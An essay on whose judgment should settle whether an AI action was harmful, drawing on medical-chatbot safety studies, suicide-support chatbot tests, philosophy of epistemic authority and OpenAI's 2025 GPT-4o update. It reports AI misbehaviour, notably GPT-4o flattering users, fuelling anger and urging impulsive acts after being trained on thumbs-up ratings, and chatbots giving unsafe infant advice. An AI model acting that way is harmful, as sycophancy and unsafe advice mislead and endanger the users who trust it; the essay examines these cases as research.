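# Deferring to expert judgment on whether an AI action was harmful

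## The question and the parts of a verdict of harm

AI systems give medical advice, talk with people in distress and carry out tasks on their users' computers. People often disagree about whether a particular action did any harm. Experts and laypeople can disagree, as when a user finds an answer helpful but a doctor finds it dangerous. Developers use such verdicts to decide what their systems should do next time, so it matters whose verdict they accept. Whether the expert's verdict should replace the layperson's depends partly on who judges better and partly on who has the right to decide.

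### Two cases

In Case A, a parent asks a chatbot how to help a sick one-week-old baby. The chatbot kindly suggests salty broth. The parent finds the advice sensible because many families give broth to the sick. A physician who reads the exchange sees a danger to the baby's life. This hypothetical case comes from the rating instructions for physicians in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025).

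In Case B, an adult tells a chatbot about thoughts of suicide and asks for privacy. The chatbot gives a crisis line number once. The user declines it, and the chatbot keeps talking attentively without pressing for a referral. The user is grateful, but a clinician reads the transcript and objects.

Case B is also a composite. The user's wishes resemble those recorded in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed people who use AI for emotional support. The chatbot's behavior is ordinary. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbots suggested outside help in every conversation, nearly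 always in the first reply. The least persistent chatbot kept recommending it through an average of 0.01 refusals and the most persistent through 9.94. Eight of the 17 gave up after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. When the scripted user told Claude Opus 5, "I'd rather keep talking to you," the model promised to stay and still checked whether the user was safe, but it stopped mentioning crisis lines and other help.

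### Who "we" are

The term "impact aligned" from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, should cover both cases. Evan Hubinger, a researcher in the field, counts a system as impact aligned with humans if it takes no actions "that we would judge to be bad/problematic/dangerous/catastrophic." Paul Christiano's narrower notion, intent alignment, requires only that the system try to do what its operator wants. A system can meet this standard and still make mistakes out of ignorance, as the chatbot in Case A may have done.

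Christiano's test at least refers to a definite person, the operator. Hubinger's refers to "we", and in both cases we disagree. The physician would judge the broth advice dangerous and the parent would not, so the definition alone cannot settle whether the chatbot acted in an aligned way. (Hubinger offered it to sort technical problems from one another, a job for which the identity of the judge hardly matters.)

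One could read "would" as referring only to the verdict people would reach if they knew the facts. That works fairly well for Case A, because a parent who learned what broth can do to a newborn would presumably stop finding the advice sensible. It helps much less in Case B, where the user and the clinician could know all the same things and still disagree.

### Four questions inside one verdict

"Harm" is a loose word, which is part of the trouble. The philosopher Ben Bradley called the concept a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved ones. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a paper on the harms that forecasts can do, lists three senses common in law and philosophy: damage, unjust treatment, and the defeat of an interest. Two people can therefore answer "was it harmful?" differently because they heard different questions. A verdict on an AI action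 usually bundles together answers to four:

1. What did the action cause, or risk causing?
2. Did that set back someone's interests?
3. Was the action justified, given the alternatives?
4. Did it meet the standard of conduct that applied?

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm in terms of causation. Under its definition, doing *x* rather than *x′* caused one outcome rather than another if *x* and the first outcome both happened, and swapping *x* for *x′* would have brought about the second. The swap may be made while holding some other facts fixed as they actually were. The paper gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person concerned, and sets a default utility *d* for comparison. Roughly, an action does harm when it causes the utility of the outcome to fall below *d*.

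In Case A, *x* is the broth advice and *x′* might be advice to keep to breast milk or formula and call a doctor. The physicians worry that water, soup and herbal tea can upset an infant's electrolytes, the salts in the blood, badly enough to kill. If the parent gives the broth and the baby falls gravely ill, the advice caused harm under almost any default. If the parent never makes the broth, the advice caused no harm but still carried a risk. The physician's objection is about that risk, so a parent does not answer it by pointing out that the baby is healthy and no harm was done. Draelos and colleagues classed an answer as unsafe if it *could* harm a patient who acted on it.

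In Case B the complaint is about something the chatbot failed to do. Beckers and his coauthors accept that failing to act, such as not watering a neighbor's plants after promising to, can be a cause of what follows, in this case the plants' death. But *Counterfactual harm* (2022), a paper on defining harm for AI systems, points out that the line between harming someone through inaction and merely failing to benefit them is unclear. The verdict depends heavily on what the conversation is compared with. It may have left the user better off than a night with nobody to talk to, but worse off than a conversation that ended with a call to a crisis line.

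Beckers and colleagues expect people to disagree about the default, and they consider it a strength of their definition that it shows where the disagreement lies. In one of their examples, a diagnostic system that is more accurate than human doctors overall misses a patient's operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital can agree on every medical fact and still choose different defaults. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system, which it defends as the best policy available.

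**Interests.** The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as the "thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest", where an interest is anything in which a person has a stake. In Case A, the parent and the physician agree on this part, since both want the baby to live.

The user in Case B has conflicting interests in staying alive, keeping a confidence, and staying out of a psychiatric ward. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, report that some people avoid helplines because a call might end in an involuntary psychiatric hold, and that emergency rescue can be fraught for minorities at higher risk of police violence. A clinician will tend to put survival ahead of privacy, which was the user's priority, at least that night.

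The user's gratitude is evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the action was harmful. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, observe that people may fail to feel a setback that any reasonable observer would see, perhaps because they have adapted their preferences to bad circumstances. They add that people can have a stake in things that seem unreasonable to others, which makes it hard to say whether a loss counts as harm. A clinician could cite the first observation against the user in Case B. The user could reply that the second applies to the clinician, who may have trouble judging harm because the user's stake seems unreasonable to them.

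**Justification.** Feinberg distinguished harms from wrongs. An attacker who is hurt when the victim fights back has been harmed, but not wronged. Diberardino and colleagues apply the distinction to algorithms. A system that calculates the best radiation dose for a cancer patient causes damage to the patient's body, but normally nobody has wronged the patient. So agreeing that an action caused a setback doesn't settle whether it was justified. That also depends on what else the system could have done.

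Nothing justifies the advice to give a newborn broth, because the safe answer would have been just as kind and no harder to follow. Anyone who accepts that broth is dangerous to a newborn will therefore reject the advice.

Every option in Case B has a drawback. Pressing the referral can fail. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to conversational AI during a mental health crisis, grew frustrated because the system mostly kept telling them to call a helpline, and went to sleep without calling. Ending the conversation could be worse, and Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that abandoning a user in a crisis may itself be a harm. But the clinician's objection also has support. Nepal and colleagues, three of whom work in psychiatry, find it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal. They also found that the chatbots that gave up sooner more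 often presented themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80 across the 17), whereas training in suicide prevention aims to connect the person with other people. However, they acknowledge that repetition alone falls short, that nobody has tested which kind of persistence works best, and that it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. The clinician's objection is much less certain than the expert objection in Case A.

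**Standards of conduct.** When people judge each other, they often ask what the other person meant to do. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so laws that depend on intention might let harmful uses of AI escape liability. They propose objective standards of behavior instead. One familiar standard presumes that actors intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions (Ayres and Balkin, Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). Under this standard, the kind tone of the broth advice would not excuse it.

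An objective standard still needs a source. The physicians who rated chatbot answers for Draelos and her coauthors asked whether each one was as good as a written answer from a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty. The broth advice plainly fails that test. A parent could reply that a free chatbot is more like a well-meaning neighbor, and a neighbor who recommended broth in good faith might deserve little blame. That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't make the broth any safer.

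Several conflicting standards apply to Case B. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and a chatbot that gives a crisis number once has arguably done so. Gatekeeper training, which teaches laypeople to help someone in a suicidal crisis, sets a higher standard. Helpers are taught to try to persuade the person to accept help and to work through whatever stands in the way. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to professional help. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, lets users turn off suggestions of professional help only "if risk indicators are absent", and in Case B they are present. But it also tells Claude to respect people's right to make choices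 within their own purview, even choices that may harm them. Unlike chatbots, clinicians have a duty of care and enforceable legal rules about when to step in, so a clinician who objects in Case B may be holding the chatbot to the rules of a profession it doesn't belong to.

The only important disagreement between the parent and the physician in Case A is about what broth does to a week-old baby. This is mainly a dispute of fact, and the physician knows the answer. Facts would help in Case B too. But suppose a trial showed that a third referral led a few more users in a hundred to call a crisis line and drove a few others away from the conversation. The clinician and the user could both accept that result and still disagree about how much privacy to give up for a small gain in safety. That is mainly a dispute of value, and it is much less obvious that clinical training equips anyone to settle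 it.

### The people who judge

"Expert" covers people with different skills. A domain specialist knows the subject that the action concerns, as a pediatrician knows newborns or a security engineer knows networks. An ethicist is trained in moral philosophy or applied ethics, and might help judge when concern for a person's safety justifies going against that person's wishes, but has no special knowledge of a medical subject such as electrolytes. A professional reviewer assesses AI conduct against a stated standard as their job, either for the developer or from outside. These roles can overlap. A physician whom a company pays to score chatbot answers is both a domain specialist and a professional reviewer, and may reach a different verdict with the company's scoring guide than without it.

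Lay judges, by contrast, have no special training in the matter. They include users, jurors and the crowd workers whom companies pay to rate answers. Affected people are those whose own interests are at stake, and they may or may not be lay judges. In Case A the affected person is mainly the baby, who cannot judge anything, so the parent judges on the baby's behalf. In Case B the user is both a lay judge and an affected person, while a crowd worker who rates the same transcript is a lay judge with nothing at stake. Some affected people never use the system, such as an employee who loses a job because of an automated layoff decision. An affected person can also be an expert, as when the parent in Case A is a nurse.

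The distinction matters when lay and expert verdicts conflict. A crowd worker who disagrees with a clinician about Case B has only an opinion to offer. The user also has an opinion, but the decision will affect the user's life, and the user has a claim to be heard even if they judge the case badly.

### Advice, deference and override

A lay judge can take an expert's advice or defer to the expert. To defer is to adopt another person's verdict because it is theirs. Suppose the physician in Case A explains to the parent how salt and water act on a newborn's blood, and the parent follows the explanation and changes their mind. The parent has taken advice, and the new verdict is their own because they understand the reasons for it. The parent defers if they cannot follow the explanation, or never hear one, and accept that the broth was dangerous because the physician thinks so.

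Override does not require anyone to change their mind. The developer might ask a thousand parents to rate the broth advice, find that most of them like it, and still mark it as harmful because two pediatricians said it was. The parents can keep their opinion, but it no longer affects what the chatbot tells other families.

A person can refuse to take advice or to defer, but an override is set up by somebody else and binds people who disagree with it and may never have heard of it. Showing that the physician is more likely to be right may be enough to justify recommending deference in Case A. A developer that overrides the grateful user in Case B also has to explain what entitles it, or the clinicians it consults, to decide for someone else.

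## What domain specialists see that lay judges miss

The case for letting a physician overrule a parent starts from the claim that people often approve of AI actions that could hurt them. The broth example makes this claim plausible, but one hypothetical cannot show how often lay judges miss a danger. What they miss also matters, because a specialist who knows more facts has a stronger claim to deference than one who merely weighs comfort against caution differently.

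### Medical advice

For the study behind Case A, Draelos and colleagues gathered 222 questions of the sort people type into search engines, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. They put each question to four public chatbots in late 2024. Fifteen physicians licensed in the United States judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They marked an answer as problematic if it fell short of the board-certified standard, and tagged its faults. The tags included "unsafe", false or outdated content, missing information and failure to ask about the patient's history.

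The physicians found problems in 21.6% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 27.5% from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% from GPT-4o and 43.2% from Llama, nearly all of these from version 3.1. They judged 5.0% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13.1% of Llama's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's. Gemini's rate fell between Claude's and Llama's.

Some of the faults were errors. Gemini told a mother with herpes that she could express milk from the affected breast and feed it to her baby, for whom the infection is often fatal. Llama recommended putting tea tree oil, which can damage the eye, on crusty eyelashes. Other faults were omissions. Gemini's advice after a miscarriage was sympathetic but left out when to go to an emergency department. The most common fault was failing to ask a question that a doctor would have asked. Lay readers will struggle to catch an omission because nothing on the page looks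 wrong.

In most of these examples, the physician knows facts that the lay judge doesn't. No mother who knew about the infection would want to give her baby the milk. But the physicians were also more cautious. One of them faulted an answer about a child who had swallowed a penny because the child might have swallowed something else, such as a button battery, which can kill. A parent who watched the child swallow the penny could reasonably find this caution excessive. Values partly determine how likely a danger must be before an answer has to mention it, and the physician and the parent may have different decision thresholds (the probability of harm above which a judge calls an action harmful).

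Draelos and colleagues had no lay raters, so their figures don't show that patients would have missed the dangers. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues did compare physicians' and lay people's judgments in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), using answers from GPT-3, a much older model. Four physicians rated 150 of its answers and put 44% of them in a low-accuracy group. About a hundred lay people then read a mixture of high-accuracy, low-accuracy and doctors' answers without knowing who had written them. They called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors'.

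This is fairly direct evidence that lay readers can approve of bad advice, but the physicians were biased too. Three of the four also rated the doctors' answers, knowing which answers came from AI, and scored the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same answers blind and found no significant difference. So part of that 44% may reflect distrust of AI rather than errors that the lay readers overlooked. An answer could also fall in the low group because several physicians had said "maybe", which is a weaker judgment than calling it dangerous.

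More expertise seems to uncover more errors, though not consistently. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared drug advice from physicians and a chatbot, three evaluators with different levels of expertise each checked 70 pairs of answers. The expert found factual errors in 39 of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the beginner in 32. The expert also found the most errors in the physicians' answers. Yet all three preferred the physician's answer in at least 68 of the 70 pairs, so expertise affected how many errors they found much more than which answers they preferred.

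The chatbots that Draelos and colleagues tested are now two years old, and newer results are mixed. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) had four medical practitioners rate answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. In over 90% of their ratings for each model, the practitioners agreed that the answer was safe. Replies from forum members tagged as physicians scored significantly worse on safety, and on everything else except citing references. Those replies don't measure what doctors do in a clinic, but they show why a chatbot's safety needs to be compared with that of physicians. Nobody knows how often physicians give unsafe written answers, though Draelos and colleagues expect the rate to be far below 5%.

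*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, the latest from February 2026. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the conversations instead of a clinician, and it classed about one in five as high-risk. The rate rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in two of them. One bad message was enough to make a whole conversation high-risk, which partly explains why the figure is so much worse than the one from Reddit.

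Their second finding complicates the idea that the specialist sees more. When the judge also received what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to fast may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. A physician who reads only the answer doesn't know about the ulcer, and the user may not know that it matters, so judging the advice requires both the physician and the user's history.

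### Emotional support

Warmth can make a bad answer harder to spot. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, notes that replies with higher empathy ratings sometimes had more potential for harm. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) looked for a specific fault of this kind. They distinguished between supportive replies that soothe the person, reframe the situation, or endorse the person's own account of what happened and who is to blame.

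In one study, GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing than the default. The friend also endorsed more (by 0.21 standard deviations) and reframed less, while the therapist endorsed less (by 0.10) and reframed more.

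Next, 94 lay adults rated a sample of 90 replies. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave the default replies an average of 2.73 for helpfulness, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. The similar scores aren't very surprising, since the average shifts in endorsement were small and the helpfulness scale wasn't meant to detect them. In a more telling test, the lay raters looked for endorsement directly. Two annotators from a professional counseling program had independently coded 60 of the replies, and both had marked some form of endorsement as present in 30 instances. The majority of lay raters caught 18 of those 30 and correctly left 86% of the absent cases unmarked.

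So the lay raters missed things even when told what to look for. However, the two trained experts also often disagreed about what counted as endorsement. Their agreement was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and with so few replies the true figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Three psychiatrists who scored 360 mental health answers for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) also differed systematically. The average lay score for endorsement agreed with the average expert score at 0.41, about as well as the two experts agreed with each other. Averaging makes both groups look more reliable than their individual members, but even so, these figures don't show a sharp divide between expert and lay judgment.

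The trained annotators were better at noticing what a reply was doing, which is a factual matter. A clinician who reads the transcript in Case B might likewise notice the chatbot endorsing the view that the user's family can't be trusted, where the user noticed only kindness. Whether that endorsement does any harm is a separate question. Chi and colleagues think endorsement could feed a person's anger or distress, but they didn't measure this, and they accept that it can be right when someone really has been treated unfairly. Being able to spot endorsement also doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much comfort tonight is worth if it makes a quarrel last longer.

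The lay raters were also reading about strangers' troubles, whereas someone who had lived through the quarrel might know that the endorsed account was true.

### Experts as the yardstick

All of these comparisons use expert opinion as the answer key, so they can measure how far lay people depart from experts but not whether the experts are right. When Shekar's lay participants approved of an answer that the physicians had marked down, the researchers counted it as a lay mistake, and the results would have been the same if the physicians had been wrong.

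That doesn't make the experts' verdicts arbitrary. The warning about infants and water, for instance, rests on more than professional opinion, because one of Draelos's physicians noted that babies have died after their caregivers gave them water. But nobody tracked what people did with any of the 888 answers. Draelos and colleagues paired each of their examples with a worst-case outcome, which they say is not necessarily the most likely one.

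Researchers could use outcome data to test the judges as well as the chatbots. They could follow people who had asked a chatbot about the same complaint, and record who got care in time, who took a wrong dose and who spent a night in an emergency room unnecessarily. They could then check whether the physicians' ratings predicted those results better than the lay ratings did. The physicians might be right about the infected milk but worry too much about pennies. For emotional support, researchers could randomly assign people to an endorsing or a reframing reply, then ask a week later how angry they still were and whether they had spoken to the person they were angry with.

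Such a study would be slow, and it would be unethical to assign newborns to receive the broth. It would also fail to settle some disagreements. If reframing replies left people calmer but feeling less understood, the clinician and the user could still disagree about which reply was better.

### Harm ratings that change with the wording

Another test of lay judgment, which needs no expert answer key, is whether people agree with themselves. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people online and had each rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (the greatest potential harm). The prompts were requests a user might send to an AI system, so the raters judged what people ask for, not what an AI did. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline cases to study disagreement, much of which they regard as a sign of differing values.

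Raters tended to give higher scores to prompts that involved visible dangers (harm to children, self-harm or crime) and lower scores where there were signs of psychological or social harm. If lay judges in general give less weight to harms they can't picture, that might help explain why they miss endorsement, though the two studies are too different to settle it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model toward responses that people rate highly.) They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning but different in wording, and compared the scores each person gave to the two prompts in a pair. The scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of the 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100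 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring the alarms, and 0 to a more technical request to raise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

A difference in values can't easily explain this, since the same person gave both scores. The rater may have been careless, or the second request may have sounded like ordinary engineering. A nuclear engineer would probably have seen the same danger in both. That would be a useful factual advantage, because a specialist can recognize a danger without the word "alarms" as a cue. But Ghafouri and colleagues tested no engineers or other specialists, and experts may also react to particular words. The researchers also used their own expert judgment to decide which prompts were equivalent.

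Raters who were less consistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. But consistency and severity may go together for reasons unrelated to good judgment, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent however the prompts are worded. The flipped verdicts therefore don't show that the steadier raters were right or that the crowd had been too lenient. A company also couldn't easily screen for consistent raters in advance, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

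This evidence supports less than the medical studies do. It gives a developer reason to distrust a single lay score and to ask about the same action in several wordings, but no direct reason to think a specialist would score the action better.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to choose between its users' ratings and its testers' unease about a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of pleasing the user at the expense of honesty or good sense.

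Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had spent time talking with the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh that feeling against measurements that all favored the update, and it sided with the users and launched.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later wrote that the launch was "the wrong call" and that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measures.

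This case only partly supports the experts. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. The testers had noticed something but could not say what harm it would do. If an executive had asked for their reasons, they could have offered little to outweigh the A/B tests.

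OpenAI describes these reviewers as experienced model designers who had absorbed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. That makes them professional reviewers, but not domain specialists in the sense that a pediatrician is. They were also company insiders, and their independence is a separate question. Their advantage probably came partly from factual knowledge of how earlier models had behaved, gained through long practice, and partly from judging the new model against a standard that the company had written and that includes its values. Users who enjoyed the flattery had not agreed to that standard.

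Users disagreed, and some helped to expose the sycophancy that user approval had let through. OpenAI monitored user feedback in the days after the launch and, in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, thanked everyone who had spoken up. The difference may lie partly in what the company asked users. A thumbs-up records how one reply felt when the user read it, but someone who has talked with a model for several days can notice that it praises every idea, including the bad ones. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, admitting that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

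OpenAI also committed to blocking future launches based on the testers' qualitative judgment, even when A/B tests look good. This comes close to letting a reviewer's misgivings override the approval of users who tried the model. One hunch that proved right is weak evidence for such a rule. To know how much weight to give the next hunch, the company would have to count the earlier updates that also felt slightly off to someone but caused no trouble.

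## The argument that the better judge should be believed

The simplest argument for deferring to experts, including OpenAI's testers, rests on track records: if someone gets a certain kind of question right more often than you do, you should take their word on it. For a verdict of harm, the argument runs like this:

1. There is a correct answer to whether the action was harmful.
2. The expert is more likely than the lay judge to reach it.
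3. The lay judge can tell that this is so.
4. People should believe whichever source they can tell is more likely to be right.
5. Therefore the lay judge should adopt the expert's verdict.

If the argument works, the parent in Case A should accept that the broth was dangerous even if they don't understand the physician's explanation about electrolytes. The argument would not by itself justify an override.

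Premise 3 is included because a better judge is of no use to people who can't identify that judge. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes people who know more from people who are only believed to know more, and observes that believers in conspiracy theories often mistake charlatans for authorities. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik go further and hold that nobody has expert authority unless the public regards them as an expert. On that view, a pediatrician whom parents distrusted would have no authority about the broth, however much the pediatrician knew about newborns. Watson (2025) rejects the view, and the numbered argument doesn't depend on it, since it requires only that a lay judge can recognize expertise that already exists.

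### From obeying to believing

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the underlying idea for practical authorities, such as courts and governments, which tell people what to do. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, explains that, for Raz, an authority performs a service. People already have reasons to act in certain ways, and an authority is normally legitimate if they would follow those reasons better by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. To get this benefit, they have to let the directive replace their own weighing of the reasons. Two neighbors who take a quarrel to an arbitrator gain nothing if each obeys the ruling only when they agree with it. Raz called a reason that replaces other reasons "preemptive".

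In 2012 the philosopher Linda Zagzebski carried this over to belief. Roughly, someone is an epistemic authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I'm more likely to get the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to figure it out myself. Her preemption thesis is that the authority's belief then replaces my own reasons on the matter rather than being added to them. Suppose the parent's grandmother gave broth to all her babies and they thrived. A parent who preempts will still remember this but will no longer count it for or against the broth.

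Jennifer Lackey and others defend a rival position, the total evidence view, in which the lay judge weighs the expert's word as one piece of evidence among others. The parent could give the physician's word great weight and still give some weight to the grandmother's. The two views usually lead to the same verdict, but they differ when the lay judge feels very sure that the expert is wrong.

Believing an expert differs from obeying an authority because an authority can create new reasons. Keren points out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) that a law telling everyone to drive on the left creates a duty that nobody had before. A physician can't make broth dangerous by saying so. The physician can only pass on the force of existing reasons, so if those reasons are bad, the parent gets nothing from the physician's standing.

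### What overriding the expert costs

Zagzebski's main defense of preemption comes from Raz, who imagined deciding whether to sell some shares. All you know about a financial expert is that she gets such decisions right more often than you do. If you give her opinion extra weight but sometimes go with your own, you will do better than you would alone but worse than she does. You can match her record only by always following her.

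Suppose a physician judges 90 out of 100 chatbot answers correctly, a parent judges 60 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 58 answers and be right on 54 of those. On the 42 where they disagree, the physician will be right on 36 and the parent on 6.

A parent who always defers gets 90 verdicts right. Suppose instead that the parent feels sure in 14 of the 42 disagreements and overrides the physician in those, but is no more or less likely to be right when sure. The parent gains 2 correct verdicts, loses 12, and ends up with 80.

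Lackey has suggested that you could do better than the expert by deferring except when you are sure the expert is wrong. In the example, this works only if more than half of the parent's overrides fall on the physician's six mistakes, so the parent's certainty would have to be rare and very accurate. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, doubts that it would be, because a layperson's confidence that an expert is wrong often comes from not knowing the field.

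People can be certain and still be badly wrong, as in the Monty Hall puzzle, which Grundmann uses as an example in *Preemptive Authority* (2021). A game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host opens another door, which has no car behind it, and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. About 85% of people keep their first door because the two doors look equally good to them, but switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds.

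Keren has a better way to improve on the expert's error rate, which is to suspend judgment when the two of you disagree. If the parent accepts only the verdicts on which both agree, 4 out of 58 will be wrong, or 7%, compared with the physician's 10%. The parent will then have no opinion about the other 42 answers. That may be fine for someone who only wants to avoid false beliefs, but the person deciding about the shares can't do this, because not deciding amounts to not selling. The parent is in a similar position, because the baby has to be fed something tonight. A developer can send disputed answers for a second opinion, but its chatbot will keep answering parents in the meantime.

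Keren also finds a gap in premise 4. In Keren's example, Al is very likely to be wrong about some question, and Sue, a sophomore, is slightly less likely to be. Knowing this hardly justifies Al in believing whatever Sue says. An expert therefore has to be reliable, not just more reliable than the lay judge. This is a worry for judgments about emotional support. Whenever the two counseling annotators in the study by Chi and colleagues disagreed about whether a reply endorsed someone's story, at least one was wrong. Such annotators could be more accurate than the crowd and still not be reliable enough to defer to.

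### Understanding, blind trust and obvious errors

Jäger objects that preemption leaves out understanding. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he contrasts a "Hobbesian" authority, whose beliefs people adopt, with a "Socratic" one, who helps them see where their own reasons fit. A good teacher wants pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than throw away their reasons and copy the answer.

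The parent could suffer from this loss. Someone who accepts that broth is bad for newborns but doesn't understand about electrolytes may next offer water or herbal tea, which carry the same danger. Grundmann replies that people can defer first and learn the reasons afterward, and in an emergency that is clearly the right order. So Jäger's point is a good reason for the physician to explain, but it doesn't justify waiting for the explanation before pouring the broth away.

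Experts can lose out as well. Jäger, building on an argument by Sarah Wright, notes that laypeople's naive questions can alert an authority to blind spots, at least in subjects such as philosophy and politics. A reviewer who receives only the crowd's scores does not hear these questions.

Katherine Dormandy's objection, as Jäger presents it, is that preemption discards reasons that support the expert's view. Suppose the parent already doubted the broth because a midwife once said that newborns need only milk. Under preemption, the parent would drop the midwife's remark on hearing from the physician, but Dormandy argues that two good reasons support a belief better than one. Defenders of preemption answer that the physician has probably taken such facts into account already, so the parent would be counting them twice. Jäger doubts that anyone has substantiated this charge of double counting.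 The dispute matters little for verdicts of harm, because the parent rejects the broth either way and only the degree of confidence differs. The midwife's remark would still be worth remembering in case the "physician" turned out to be a fraud.

Lackey's objections are the most serious for anyone who wants to rely on experts in practice. If a trusted doctor says to take 4,000 pills an hour, nobody should do it. Zagzebski agrees, and says that you can stop treating the doctor as an authority. But Lackey objects that if the doctor's word has replaced all your own reasons about medicine, you have none left for recognizing that the advice is crazy. People raised among fanatics have a similar problem, since they will choose fanatics as their authorities and then have no reasons left to correct them. Jäger answers that fanatics don't really know more and so aren't authorities, but he admits that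 this doesn't help the people who trust them.

In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey adds the case of a doctor who sexually assaults a patient while assuring her that the procedure is standard. Preemption seems to require the patient to believe him. Hexsel replies that preemption applies to what experts believe, and this doctor doesn't believe what he is saying. Once the assault has begun, the patient also has plenty of evidence that he is lying. The reply is sound, but it adds to premise 2 the condition that the expert must report the answer honestly, as well as being more likely to know it.

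### The repaired version

In a paper also titled *Epistemic Authority*, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann base preemption on a more familiar principle. They argue that learning an expert's view gives a layperson an undercutting defeater, a reason to stop relying on some of one's evidence. In Grundmann's example, a man named Fred sees some widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red lamp is shining on them. The colleague hasn't said that the widgets are some other color, but Fred can no longer use their appearance as evidence, however often or carefully he looks.

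The physician's verdict is supposed to work like the news about the lamp. Suppose the physician is 95% sure that the broth is dangerous. The parent also considers the grandmother's experience and ends up 85% sure. But the physician already knows that many families give babies broth and that most of those babies survive, and has judged this to be weak evidence. The ten-point drop therefore comes from evidence that a better judge has already weighed. If the parent realizes this, going with 85% is irrational by the parent's own standards.

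This version is narrower than Zagzebski's. Grundmann sets three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that:

- they hold relevant evidence that the expert hasn't considered;
- the expert is relying on reasons from outside the expert's own field;
- the evidence allows more than one equally rational answer.

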